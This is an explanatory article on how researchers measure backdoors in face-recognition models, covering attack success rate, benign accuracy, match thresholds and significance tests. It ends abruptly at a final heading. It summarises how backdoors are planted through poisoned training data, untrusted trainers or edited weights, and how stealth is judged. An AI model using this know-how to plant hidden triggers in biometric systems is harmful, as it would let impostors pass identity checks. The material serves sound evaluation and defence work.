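# Measuring backdoors in face-recognition models: attack success rate and benign accuracy

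## Face recognition, backdoors and the two numbers used to judge them

Face recognition software decides whose face an image shows, or whether two images show the same face. People use it to unlock phones, border gates use it to compare travellers with their passports, and some companies use it in place of door badges. Current systems rely on deep neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled photographs. An attacker who controls part of the training, or has access to the finished model, can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only for inputs or people the attacker chose. The model still works normally for almost everyone else.

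Researchers usually report two numbers for a backdoor attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack trials in which the model gives the result the attacker wants, and it measures the strength of the backdoor. Benign accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs that do not involve the backdoor. If the attack barely changes it, researchers consider the backdoor stealthy. They compute both numbers differently for the two kinds of model in use, because each kind produces a different type of output.

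### Classifiers and embedding models

A closed-set classifier assigns each face to one of a fixed list of people known in training. It gives every name on the list a probability and chooses the name with the highest. A firm with 500 employees could train one on photographs of all 500. The classifier would label a visitor as one of the employees, since the list has no entry for strangers, unless the firm added a rule for doubtful cases. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, accepted a name only if its probability was above 0.85; otherwise the output was "not sure".

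An embedding model, or feature extractor, turns a face into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training moves the vectors of one person's photographs close together and those of different people apart. The model can then compare people who never appeared in its training data. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors across whole face-recognition systems, used models that produce 512 numbers per face.

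Software then compares two vectors, often by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If the similarity is above a threshold, the system declares that the two faces belong to the same person. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) explain in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* that some systems measure Euclidean distance instead. A smaller distance means a closer resemblance, so these systems declare a match when the distance is below the threshold.

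Most earlier backdoor research on faces used closed-set classifiers. Le Roux and colleagues object that these do not reflect modern biometric systems, which compare embeddings. Much of the published evidence therefore concerns a type of model that the best current systems no longer use for matching.

### Verification, identification and the threshold

In one-to-one verification, a person claims an identity and the system checks the claim. *A Tale of Two Errors*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial face-recognition software, uses a phone as its example. During setup, called enrolment, the phone stores a mathematical representation of the owner's face. At each attempt to unlock it, the phone makes a new representation, computes a similarity score between the two, and unlocks if the score is above a threshold.

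One-to-many identification searches a gallery of enrolled people for the face in front of the camera, with no claimed identity to check. Grother, Micheals and Phillips, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, treat verification and identification as the same problem: searching a list of N people for someone who may or may not be on it, with N = 1 for verification. They call the task closed-set identification when everyone who appears is certain to be on the list, in which case false acceptance cannot occur. A closed-set classifier relies on the same assumption, so a single accuracy figure can describe it, whereas matching against a threshold needs two error rates.

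The false match rate (FMR) is the share of image pairs showing different people that the system classifies as the same person. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of image pairs showing the same person that it classifies as different people. Many papers call these rates the false acceptance rate (FAR) and the false rejection rate (FRR).

Suppose a tester scores twenty pairs of photographs. In ten pairs, both photographs show the same person, and the scores are 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.75, 0.71, 0.66, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.43. In the other ten, the photographs show different people, and the scores are 0.58, 0.47, 0.41, 0.36, 0.30, 0.27, 0.22, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.04. The error counts at three thresholds are as follows.

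| Threshold | Different people declared the same | FMR | Same person declared different | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 2 of 10 | 20% |

The model and the photographs are the same in every row. An attacker can get false matches more easily at a threshold of 0.40 than at 0.60, so an attack success rate over pairs means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

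Deployed systems allow far fewer false matches than this. NIST suggests that about one in 10,000 is a reasonable rate for unlocking a phone. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares error rates across age, sex and region of birth. It sets a separate threshold for each algorithm so that the algorithm's overall FMR is 0.00003 in one table and 0.00001 in another. Ten pairs are too few to measure rates that low, and NIST's evaluations compare millions of templates.

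Small error rates also add up in a search. If a system compares a stranger with each of 10,000 enrolled people at an FMR of 0.00003, and the errors are independent, the stranger will match at least one of them in about 26% of searches. This estimate is only a guide, because some search algorithms do not make separate one-to-one comparisons, and testers have to measure those directly. NIST (2019) uses separate terms for the error rates of a search, the false positive and false negative identification rates (FPIR and FNIR).

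### What a backdoor is and how it gets in

The trigger is the pattern or object that activates a backdoor. In the opening example of Chen and colleagues, it is a pair of ordinary reading glasses. The system identifies anyone wearing them as one particular person, the target, and a different pair of glasses has no effect. Some backdoors need no added object and react to a particular person's face. Chen and colleagues also built a backdoor of this kind, in which the key is a single photograph of the attacker and the model responds to slight variations of it. They compare these backdoors to older software backdoors, in which a program runs normally until someone types a secret password.

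An attacker can put a backdoor in a model by altering its training data, training the model on someone else's behalf, or editing its weights, which are the numbers that training sets inside the network.

Altering the training data requires the least access. The attacker adds images that show the trigger and are labeled with the target's name, and the network learns that association along with everything else. The poison rate, which is the fraction of the training data the attacker altered, varies widely between experiments. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) reported success on handwritten digits when backdoored images made up 10% of the training set, while Chen and colleagues needed about 50 images among some 600,000, or less than 0.01%.

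An untrusted trainer has much more freedom. Training a large network is expensive, so many developers hand the work to a cloud provider or start from a model someone else published. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, the user specifies the network's architecture, sends the data to the trainer and receives weights back. Before returning the weights, the trainer can change the data, the labels and the settings of the learning algorithm.

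Finally, an insider or supplier with access to a finished model can insert a backdoor by changing its weights directly. NIST (2025) classes this as model poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It lists backdoor poisoning through the data separately, although the resulting behaviour can be identical.

A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an input crafted to fool an unaltered model. NIST classifies adversarial examples as evasion attacks, which happen after deployment. Gu and colleagues regard them as bugs in models that haven't been tampered with, whereas a backdoor is something the attacker adds. For example, Sharif and colleagues had earlier fooled face recognition with glasses specially made for each wearer, but Chen and colleagues point out that with a backdoor, different people can share one shop-bought pair.

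Backdoors and adversarial examples can be hard to tell apart from outside. Le Roux and colleagues also tested a wearable mask pattern optimised on unmodified embedding models. An insider enrols while wearing it, and other wearers can then pass as the insider. To a guard at the door, this would look just like a backdoor. The distinction is clearer in measurement, because an adversarial example involves only one model, so there is no change in benign accuracy to measure.

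### Why one number is not enough

A classifier that outputs the target's name for every face has an attack success rate of 100%, but it is useless, and anyone who tried it would notice within minutes. On the test set of Chen and colleagues, which held ten images of each of 1,283 people, its benign accuracy would be 0.08%. An embedding model has the equivalent fault if it gives every face the same vector, which makes every pair a match and the FMR 100%.

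An unmodified model has perfect stealth because its benign accuracy is unchanged, but it contains no attack. Its attack success rate may still be slightly above zero, because unmodified models also make mistakes, and a few of those mistakes will produce the result an attacker would want.

Between these extremes, raising the attack success rate can lower benign accuracy. Gu and colleagues found that as the share of backdoored digits in the training data rose, the attack succeeded more often on triggered images and the model made more errors on clean ones. They saw the same trade-off in a model for Swedish traffic signs, where the attacker wanted any wrong answer, when they gradually amplified the parts of the network that responded to the trigger. With no amplification, the model read 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered signs correctly. At the strongest setting, the figures were 59.4%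 and 30.8%. The 30.8% figure alone would make the attack look impressive, but the model also misread about four in ten clean signs at that setting.

The practice of measuring both numbers goes back to two 2017 papers, *BadNets* by Gu and colleagues in August and the face-recognition study by Chen and colleagues in December. Gu and colleagues derived the two measures from a scenario in which a user receives a model, tests its accuracy on a private set of images, and rejects it if the accuracy is below some minimum. The attacker therefore has two goals, to pass that test and to control the output when the trigger appears. Benign accuracy became a measure of stealth because it was the only thing the user in this scenario checked.

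Their experiments compare each backdoored model with a baseline that has no backdoor. On digits, the baseline had an average error of 0.50%. A backdoored model had an error of 0.48% on clean images and 0.56% on triggered images, measured against the attacker's chosen labels, so the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time. On US traffic signs, the baseline averaged 90.0% accuracy. A model backdoored with a yellow-square trigger averaged 89.3% and classified 90.3% of stop signs carrying the trigger as speed-limit signs.

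The traffic-sign results show that average accuracy can hide a large drop for one type of sign. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average clean accuracy fell by only 2.9 points, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Attack results also need a baseline, because some of the errors on triggered images come from the sticker itself. Adding the yellow square lowered the accuracy of a model with no backdoor from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because it covered part of the sign.

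Chen and colleagues used the same two measures for face recognition, calling them "attack success rate" (ASR) and "standard test accuracy", and required the second to stay close to that of a model trained on untouched data. They also measured the share of images with the wrong key (the wrong glasses, for example) that the model still identified as the target, which should be zero. This third measure did not become standard. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) lists clean accuracy and ASR as the two common metrics, and adds that attackers typically push ASR as high as they can while holding accuracy steady, an emphasis that has also shaped how defences are tested. *FIDA* (2026), which presents an attack on a network that produces facial representations, still supports its claims with high attack success and preserved normal performance.

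Papers agree more on the two measures than on what to call them. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) calls ASR the "fooling rate" and reports an average of 99.19%, with a clean accuracy of 98.34%, slightly better than the 97.86% of its network without a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey of models that many parties train jointly, also calls ASR "backdoor task accuracy" and calls benign accuracy "main task accuracy". *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) abbreviates clean accuracy to CACC and follows the usual interpretation, in which ASR measures an attack's strength and CACC its stealthiness. But *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) treats benign accuracy as a measure of "harmlessness" and uses "stealthiness" for how closely the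 poisoned images resemble the originals, so two papers that both report a stealthy attack may have measured different things.

The abbreviation "BA" stands for benign accuracy in *IBD-PSC* (2024) and in much other work on image classifiers, but Le Roux and colleagues use it for "backdoor attack". Readers comparing figures across papers have to check which meaning each paper uses.

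## Attack success in a classifier with a fixed list of people

To measure the attack success rate (ASR) of a closed-set classifier, a tester needs a target and a set of photographs from outside the model's training set. The tester adds the trigger to each photograph, runs the model and counts how many photographs it classifies as the target. The ASR is that count divided by the number of photographs tried. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, Xue, He and colleagues (2021) write it as F_t / F_s, where F_t is the count and F_s is the number of triggered images submitted.

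This procedure suits an all-to-one attack, in which the model takes anyone showing the trigger for the same person. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, use a narrower definition that leaves out photographs of the target:

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

Here x is a test photograph, y is the person it shows, and T(x) is the same photograph with the trigger added. The target is t, and f(T(x)) is the model's answer. The condition after the bar excludes photographs of the target, because a working model should name the target in those anyway.

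### Which photographs to count

Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize 10 people, and a tester has 10 photographs of each. The tester adds the trigger to all 100 photographs and runs two models on them. One model has no backdoor and never makes a mistake. The other has a backdoor that works on half of the photographs of people other than the target.

| Model | Target's photographs labelled as the target | Other photographs labelled as the target | ASR over all 100 | ASR over the other 90 |
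|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 10% | 0% |
| Backdoored | 10 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 55% | 50% |

Counting all 100 photographs gives the first model an ASR of 10%, although nobody has attacked it. If everyone has the same number of photographs and the model still recognises the target, including the target's photographs changes the ASR from A to A + (1 − A)/N, where N is the number of people. The difference is largest for weak attacks and short lists. An attack that failed completely would score 8.3% with 12 people, 1.6% with 62 and 0.08% with 1,283.

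N is the number of classes, which is not always the number of people in the dataset. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) includes tests on CelebA, which has photographs of about 10,000 celebrities, but divides it into eight classes, so the classifier sorts faces into groups instead of identifying people. If the groups were equal in size, including images from the target group in the ASR calculation would give a failed attack an ASR of 12.5%.

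Many papers do not state whether they exclude the target's own images when calculating ASR. Chen and colleagues define ASR as the percentage of all triggered images that the model classifies as the target, but they exclude the target's images when they test glasses other than the trigger. The choice hardly affects their results because the target is only one of 1,283 people.

Counting the target's own photographs matters a little more in the PubFig experiments in *MakeupAttack* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2024), which used 62 people. Most of the paper's PubFig percentages match a whole number of photographs out of 434, or seven per person. The lowest ASR, 3.23%, is 14 out of 434, and no whole number out of 427, the total without the target's seven photographs, gives that figure. The researchers therefore seem to have counted the target's photographs. If the model recognised all seven of them,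 that attack worked on only seven of the 427 photographs of other people, an ASR of 1.6%.

### One-to-one attacks and attacks that need only a wrong answer

In a one-to-one attack, the attacker wants the model to mistake one particular person, the source, for the target. The denominator of the ASR then includes only triggered photographs of the source. *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues, 2022) tested a defence against this kind of attack. The model could identify 12 public figures, and the attack was meant to make it label Colin Powell as George W. Bush. Before the defence was applied, the ASR was 100%.

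But the model's overall accuracy was only 42.5%. Bush appeared in 530 of the 1,560 photographs, so a model that always predicted "Bush" would have an ASR of 100% and, if the test photographs had the same proportions, an accuracy of about 34%. The reported model was not much more accurate than that, so its ASR alone is weak evidence that it had learned the trigger. Zelenkova and colleagues wanted a vulnerable model to test their defence on and did not aim for high accuracy.

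One-to-one tests also tend to be small. The dataset had 236 photographs of Powell, and the researchers used 80% of them for poisoning, leaving about 47 for ordinary training and testing. Even if all 47 were used for testing, a perfect score would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 94%.

Some attackers do not need a particular name and only want the model to get the answer wrong, for instance to avoid recognition. The simplest ASR for this goal is the share of triggered photographs that the model misidentifies, but that share includes mistakes the model would have made without the trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, correct for this by comparing two accuracies:

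ASR = 1 − A_backdoor / A_clean

A_backdoor is the accuracy on triggered images, and A_clean is the accuracy on ordinary ones. The correction can be large. At the strongest setting in Gu and colleagues' Swedish traffic-sign experiment, the model misclassified 69.2% of triggered signs, but the corrected ASR is 1 − 30.8/59.4, or 48%.

### Why a clean model needs the same test

An unmodified model can give the attacker's result by mistake, and how often it does so depends partly on how alike the source and the target look. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured this for one-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. They trained models on correct labels and tested them on triggered pictures. The models labelled 0.1% of trucks as deer and 6.1% of dogs as cats. An ASR of 6% would therefore be evidence of a weak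 backdoor for trucks and deer, but not for dogs and cats. In face recognition, such mistakes could similarly be more common between two sisters than between two strangers.

The trigger can also change the answer of a model that has no backdoor. Sunglasses hide the eyes, and if one person on the list wears them in most of the training photographs, the model may give that person's name to others who wear sunglasses. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* contains evidence that this is common. For each name on the list, its method for detecting backdoors searches a set of hats, glasses, masks, moustaches and bow ties for one that makes the model give that name. It flags a model if any accessory causes more than 80% of faces to be given the same name. At that threshold, it flagged half of the models that had no backdoor.

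The search tried many combinations and kept the best, so an accessory and a target chosen in advance would usually do much worse on a clean model. Still, the result means that even an ASR above 80% does not prove there is a backdoor without the same test on a clean model for comparison. The tester should use the same photographs, trigger and target on a model trained in the same way but without the poisoned data, and report both rates.

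The wrong-glasses test of Chen and colleagues checks how specific the backdoor is in the backdoored model, so it cannot replace this baseline. In their experiments, the wrong glasses never made the model output the target's name. The trigger-search paper similarly tests backdoors that need two accessories at once, such as a hat and a bow tie. The average ASR was 99.95% when both were present and 1.2% when one was missing.

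### Chen et al. and the first results on faces

Chen and colleagues tested their attacks in 2017 on two face-recognition networks. They trained the first, DeepID, from scratch on photographs of 1,283 people taken from YouTube videos. For the second, VGG-Face, they took a network that others had trained on clean photographs and replaced only its last layer with one trained on their own data. They added the triggers digitally in most experiments, but they also photographed volunteers wearing real glasses, which is a harder test.

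The result with about 50 poisoned images came from DeepID, where the ASR was above 90% with 57 images and a medium-sized picture of purple sunglasses pasted onto each face. Benign accuracy in these experiments stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% for the clean model. The ASR would have been at least as high without the researchers' 0.85 cut-off on the probability of a name.

Other triggers needed more poisoned images. In one version of the attack, the glasses were faint in the poisoned training images and fully visible in the test images. With 57 poisoned images and large black-framed glasses, the ASR was 7.25%. With 577, about 0.1% of the training data, the ASR was above 90% for every pair of glasses.

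VGG-Face was harder to attack with glasses. The purple sunglasses reached an attack success rate of 86.30% with 115 poisoned images and 93.13% with 230, but random noise blended into the whole picture reached 99.86% with only 11. The resistance of a network trained mostly on clean data therefore depended on the trigger.

The ASR also depended on how strongly the trigger appeared in the test. For one DeepID model poisoned with 115 images, the researchers blended the noise pattern into test faces at three strengths:

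| Share of the noise pattern in the test image | ASR |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.83% |
| 20% | 53.74% |
| 50% | 97.43% |

All three figures come from the same model, which has a benign accuracy of 97.82%. The attack nearly always succeeds when the attacker can use an obvious trigger, but almost never when the trigger has to be hidden from a guard.

The attack that used a single photograph as its key had an ASR of 100% with five poisoned images. In each of ten repetitions, the researchers tested the photograph itself and 20 copies with slight random changes to the pixels. These trials show that the model reliably recognises that photograph, but they are much weaker evidence that it would recognise new pictures of the same person in different light or from another angle.

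### Reproducing the attack

Liu and colleagues reproduced the sunglasses attack a year later to test a defence that removes parts of a network that are inactive on clean images. They used DeepID and the same 1,283 people, with 100 photographs of each, and kept a tenth of these for testing. To poison the training data, they added the sunglasses to the faces of 180 randomly chosen people and changed the labels to the target. The backdoored network had a benign accuracy of 97.8% and an ASR of 100%, although the paper later gives the ASR before the defence as 99%.

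A second group obtained this result with their own implementation, which is good evidence that the attack works on DeepID. Their replication does not test whether the result extends to other datasets or newer networks.

Attacks do not always reproduce so well. Dey and Islam repeated a published attack on CIFAR-10 that changes only the labels of training pictures. With a faint wave pattern as the trigger, they obtained an average ASR of 99.73%, compared with 99.8% in the original paper. With a small patch in the corner, they obtained 32.4%, compared with 99.9%. Benign accuracy was 89.9% in both versions of the corner-patch experiment, so it did not reflect the attack's failure in most cases.

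### MakeupAttack and the 70% cut-off

Sun and colleagues proposed makeup as a trigger in 2024 because people notice it less easily than a patch or a strange pattern on a face. A separate network adds the makeup digitally, and the attackers retrain this network as the target model is trained. Sun and colleagues compared the makeup attack with six earlier ones, using faces of 62 people from PubFig and 270 from VGGFace2, a much larger collection. They poisoned 10% of the training data, far more than Chen and colleagues did. The figures below are averages over the three types of network they tested.

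| Attack | PubFig ASR | PubFig benign accuracy | VGGFace2 ASR | VGGFace2 benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | not reported | 89.02% | not reported | 98.71% |
| BadNets (visible patch) | 100% | 87.02% | 99.56% | 98.34% |
| Blend (blended image) | 100% | 87.48% | 100% | 98.43% |
| SIG (correct labels kept) | 11.06% | 85.76% | 49.04% | 98.30% |
| Refool (reflections) | 24.99% | 85.40% | 68.08% | 98.27% |
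| WaNet (slight warping) | 23.58% | 80.72% | 99.88% | 98.34% |
| ISSBA (hidden pattern, different for each image) | 58.06% | 69.20% | 100% | 76.89% |
| MakeupAttack | 96.03% | 89.39% | 99.83% | 98.35% |

MakeupAttack's average attack success rate over both datasets was 98%. The paper reports that the attack changed benign accuracy by between −0.82 and +1.57 percentage points, although the largest drop in its results table is 0.79. The two older attacks with visible triggers had slightly higher success rates, so the argument for makeup depends on how natural it looks and how well it evades defences.

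The results include no ASR for the clean models, so readers cannot tell how often makeup alone leads to the target's name, though makeup alone is unlikely to explain a success rate near 98%. All the attacks on a dataset also had the same target, and a person with a more or less distinctive face might have given different results.

Sun and colleagues count any attack with an ASR below 70% as a failure, but they do not explain why they chose that figure. Other researchers use different figures. Chen and colleagues give above 90% as an example of a high success rate, and the trigger-search paper uses 80%. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes as strong an attack on image classifiers that had success rates of 75.0% and 70.8% on 43 types of traffic sign. The 70.8% result is less than one percentage point above Sun and colleagues' threshold. Refool failed their test with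 68.08% on VGGFace2, less than two points below the threshold.

A cut-off would make sense if it were based on what the attacker needs. An attacker with a single attempt at a guarded door needs a high success rate, but one who can try repeatedly may not. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 83% of the time. But an ASR of 30% could also mean that the trigger always works for three people in ten and never for the rest, in which case trying again would not help. The usual ASR combines everyone's photographs, so testers would have to report it separately for each person to distinguish these cases.

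Averaging over networks can hide differences just as large. ISSBA failed on PubFig with an average ASR of 58.06%, but its ASR was 99.31% on one network, 63.82% on another and 11.06% on the third. An attacker who knew which network the victim used would care only about the ASR on that network.

The cut-off also leaves out benign accuracy. On VGGFace2, ISSBA passed with an ASR of 100%, although average benign accuracy fell from 98.71% to 76.89%. The backdoored models misidentified almost one in four ordinary faces, and a user who tested them first would probably have rejected them.

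## Benign accuracy before and after the attack

ISSBA lowers benign accuracy on VGGFace2 by more than 20 points, a drop large enough to show up in almost any test. Many other attacks change benign accuracy by less than one point, and a change that small can come from how researchers set up the comparison or which test photographs they chose.

Clean benign accuracy is the model's accuracy before anyone installs the backdoor. Backdoored benign accuracy is its accuracy afterwards, on the same test set. Xue and colleagues subtract the second from the first to get the performance drop:

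D = D_c − D_b

For a classifier, each accuracy is the share of test photographs labeled with the correct person. For an embedding model, it is the share of test pairs correctly classified as the same person or different people.

In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) report benign accuracy before and after an attack on FaceNet, a popular embedding model. Their attack edits the model's last layer so that the model fails on people the attacker chose, with no trigger. They tested it on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the standard test of face verification. Across 100 attacks that each hid one person, benign accuracy averaged 99.32%, compared with 99.35% for the clean model.

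A small drop in benign accuracy counts as stealth because an owner who tests the model should notice nothing, but the owner can rarely measure the drop. Le Roux and colleagues consider owners who train on poisoned data or receive a finished model from the attacker. Neither owner has a clean version to compare against, so they can only judge the backdoored model's accuracy against what they expected. In Zehavi and colleagues' scenario, however, the attacker downloads a public model, edits it and uploads it as a fine-tuned version, so a careful owner could download the original and test both.

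### Making the two figures comparable

Accuracy before and after the attack should be measured on the same test photographs, prepared in the same way. Kilany and Mahfouz cite a rise in FaceNet's LFW accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63% when the faces were first aligned to a standard position. That 0.76-point rise is about 25 times as large as the 0.03-point drop.

The test set should also exclude inputs that activate the backdoor. The tester can leave out an added trigger, but if the backdoor reacts to a person's face, that person's photographs have to be removed, or the attack's successes will count as a loss of benign accuracy. When Zehavi and colleagues chose random people to hide, they excluded everyone in LFW, but they don't describe doing this in their experiments with named celebrities. Even a small overlap would matter, because hiding someone with two same-person pairs in LFW would lower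 accuracy by 0.03 percentage points, as much as the whole average drop. A model owner who doesn't know the target can't exclude that person, and might measure a slightly larger drop than the researchers did.

When an attacker edits a finished model, the original is the natural control. If the attacker poisons the training data instead, there is no earlier model, so researchers train a second one on clean data. This control should have the same architecture, starting weights and amount of training as the backdoored model. Suppose an attacker trains a published model further on poisoned data, and the extra training raises accuracy by one point while the backdoor lowers it by one point. A comparison with the published model would show no drop, but a comparison with a control given the same amount of extra clean training would show the one-point drop caused by the backdoor. The comparison with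 the published model still describes what an owner who has only that model would see.

Accuracy also varies by chance from one training run to the next. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, D was −0.48 points for the networks with a single-accessory backdoor, meaning they did better than the clean network, and 0.03 points for those with a two-accessory backdoor. There is little reason to think that a single-accessory backdoor improves recognition of ordinary faces. The clean figure comes from one network, and another run might have scored half a point higher. A half-point fall in a similar experiment would be equally weak evidence that a backdoor reduces accuracy. Training several clean networks from different random starts would show how much accuracy varies without an attack.

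For embedding models, the tester must also decide whether to keep the old threshold after the attack or choose a new one. Suppose a backdoor lowered every similarity score in the earlier twenty-pair example by 0.20.

| Scores | Threshold | False matches | False non-matches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 90% |
| Lowered by 0.20 | 0.50 (kept) | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
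| Lowered by 0.20 | 0.30 (refitted) | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 90% |

Keeping the threshold assumes an owner who installs the backdoored model as an update to a running system. This owner would see accuracy fall by ten points. Refitting the threshold assumes an owner who sets up the model from scratch and would see no change in accuracy. That owner also needs pairs already labelled as the same person or different people. Huang and Learned-Miller (2014) point out in *Labeled Faces in the Wild* that without labels, the only way to choose a particular threshold is to pick one at random.

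Zehavi and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the threshold, which is consistent with the owner setting it after receiving the model. They do not state whether they refitted the threshold after each attack. If they did, the 0.03-point drop excludes any loss of accuracy that refitting corrected.

Accuracy can stay the same when the scores shift, even if the threshold is unchanged. If the backdoor lowered every score by only 0.10, accuracy at the 0.50 threshold would stay at 90%, but both errors would be false non-matches. Reporting the FMR and FNMR alongside accuracy would reveal the change.

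### The LFW test and its lookalike version

*Labeled Faces in the Wild* (Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, 2007) introduced the test. The collection has 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, taken from news articles on the web. For reporting results, it provides 3,000 pairs that show the same person and 3,000 that show different people, split into ten subsets, called folds, each with 300 pairs of each kind.

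The tester finds the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on nine folds, applies it to the tenth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test fold once. The reported accuracy is the average of the ten results. Nobody pictured in the test fold appears in the other nine. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) still follows this procedure for LFW and several newer collections.

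Huang and colleagues also ask researchers to report the standard error of the average, which is the standard deviation of the results from the ten folds divided by √10. *FaceNet* (2015) does this, but *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* gives the standard deviation, which is about three times as large. Readers need to check which of the two a "±" after an LFW accuracy refers to.

Huang and colleagues also provide separate pairs for development, because trying many settings on the final test and keeping the best makes a model look more accurate than it is. Similarly, a researcher who tries twenty versions of an attack on the final pairs and publishes the one with the smallest drop in benign accuracy makes the attack look stealthier than it is.

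Most of the LFW test is easy for current models. According to *Cross-Quality LFW* (2021), LFW's creators made each same-person pair by picking a random person with at least two photographs, then two of that person's photographs. For each different-person pair, they picked two people at random and one photograph of each, so the two people often differ in age, sex or skin colour.

Kilany and Mahfouz put the best accuracies on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) above 99.8%, which means fewer than 12 errors in 6,000 pairs. Some of those errors may come from wrong labels. The LFW website lists seven test pairs that are labeled as the same person but show two different people. Its maintainers ask researchers to keep these pairs so that new results stay comparable with old ones. A model that judged every pair correctly would therefore score 99.88%.

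SLLFW (Similar-Looking LFW) replaces LFW's 3,000 different-person pairs with lookalikes and keeps the same-person pairs. *Fine-grained face verification* introduced it as FGLFW and used crowdsourcing to find the lookalikes among LFW's photographs. This was meant to imitate an impostor who deliberately seeks out someone with a similar face. According to *Face Recognition via Centralized Coordinate Learning* (2018), the people in these pairs closely resemble each other in gender, race, age and general appearance. Human accuracy was 99.85% on LFW and 92.03% on SLLFW.

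FaceNet's clean accuracy falls from 99.35% on LFW to 94.85% on SLLFW, or from 39 errors to 309. Damage should also be easier to detect on SLLFW, because more of its pairs have scores close to the threshold, where a slight change in the embeddings can reverse the decision. In Zehavi and colleagues' experiments, hiding one person lowered accuracy by 0.16 points on SLLFW, or about ten pairs, compared with two pairs on LFW.

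### Whether a drop of two pairs means anything

A test set gives only an estimate of the model's accuracy on all the faces it might meet. If the 6,000 LFW pairs are independent, the standard error of that estimate is

√(0.9935 × 0.0065 / 6000) ≈ 0.00104

or about 0.10 percentage points. If testers drew another 6,000 pairs in the same way, the clean model's accuracy could easily be 99.25% or 99.45%. The 0.03-point drop is less than a third of the standard error.

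Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, point out that the usual 95% interval, about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, contains the true value less than 95% of the time when errors are rare. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is more reliable when the error rate is near zero. For the clean model's 39 errors, the Wilson interval for accuracy is 99.11% to 99.52%.

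The other problem is that pairs can share people and photographs, so they are not fully independent. Fogliato and colleagues simulated a test that used every possible pair of images from 50 people, with five images per person. Some common methods, including a Wilson interval that ignored the overlap, could make two equally accurate algorithms look different, so they adjust the Wilson interval for shared people. The overlap in LFW is much smaller. *Unconstrained Still/Video-Based Face Verification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) reports 4,281 people in the test, so each appears in about two pairs on average.

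Both models judged the same 6000 pairs and probably made most of the same mistakes, so a paired comparison is more precise than testing them on separate sets of pairs, which would give the difference a standard error of about 0.15 points. McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which exactly one model was right. The drop in accuracy is (b − c)/6000, where b is the number of pairs that only the clean model got right and c is the number that only the backdoored model got right. If the backdoor makes no difference to accuracy, each of these b + c pairs is equally likely to favour either model. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

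| Only the clean model right (b) | Only the backdoored model right (c) | Drop in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.002 |

A net loss of two pairs is never significant at the usual 5% level. The smallest drop that can be significant is six pairs, and only if the backdoored model gains none. The last two rows have the same drop but very different p-values, so the two accuracies alone are not enough to run the test. Zehavi and colleagues publish only average accuracies. Researchers who save each model's decision on each pair could report b and c with almost no extra work.

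The paired test can give strong evidence of damage even when the standard errors of the two accuracies overlap. This happens in the last row of the table, where the accuracies would be 99.35% and 99.18%, with standard errors of 0.10 and 0.12 points. Under a rule of thumb from Huang and colleagues, this overlap would mean that the difference is not significant at the 5% level.

A high p-value does not show that a backdoor leaves benign accuracy unchanged. In the second row, the 95% interval for the drop runs from −0.12 to 0.19 points, so the true drop could be six times the measured one. A claim that the backdoor is stealthy would be more informative if it included that upper limit.

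Averaging over 100 attacks does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test pairs. Zehavi and colleagues ran ten attacks for each of the ten folds, always starting from the same clean model, which gives 60,000 decisions on 6,000 different pairs. The average evens out differences between the people they hid and between the photographs they used for each attack. But the 6,000 pairs may be unusually easy or hard, and averaging cannot correct for that because every repetition reuses them. Treating the 60,000 decisions as independent would give a standard error of 0.03 points for the accuracy, about a third of the correct value.

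### When a few people bear all the harm

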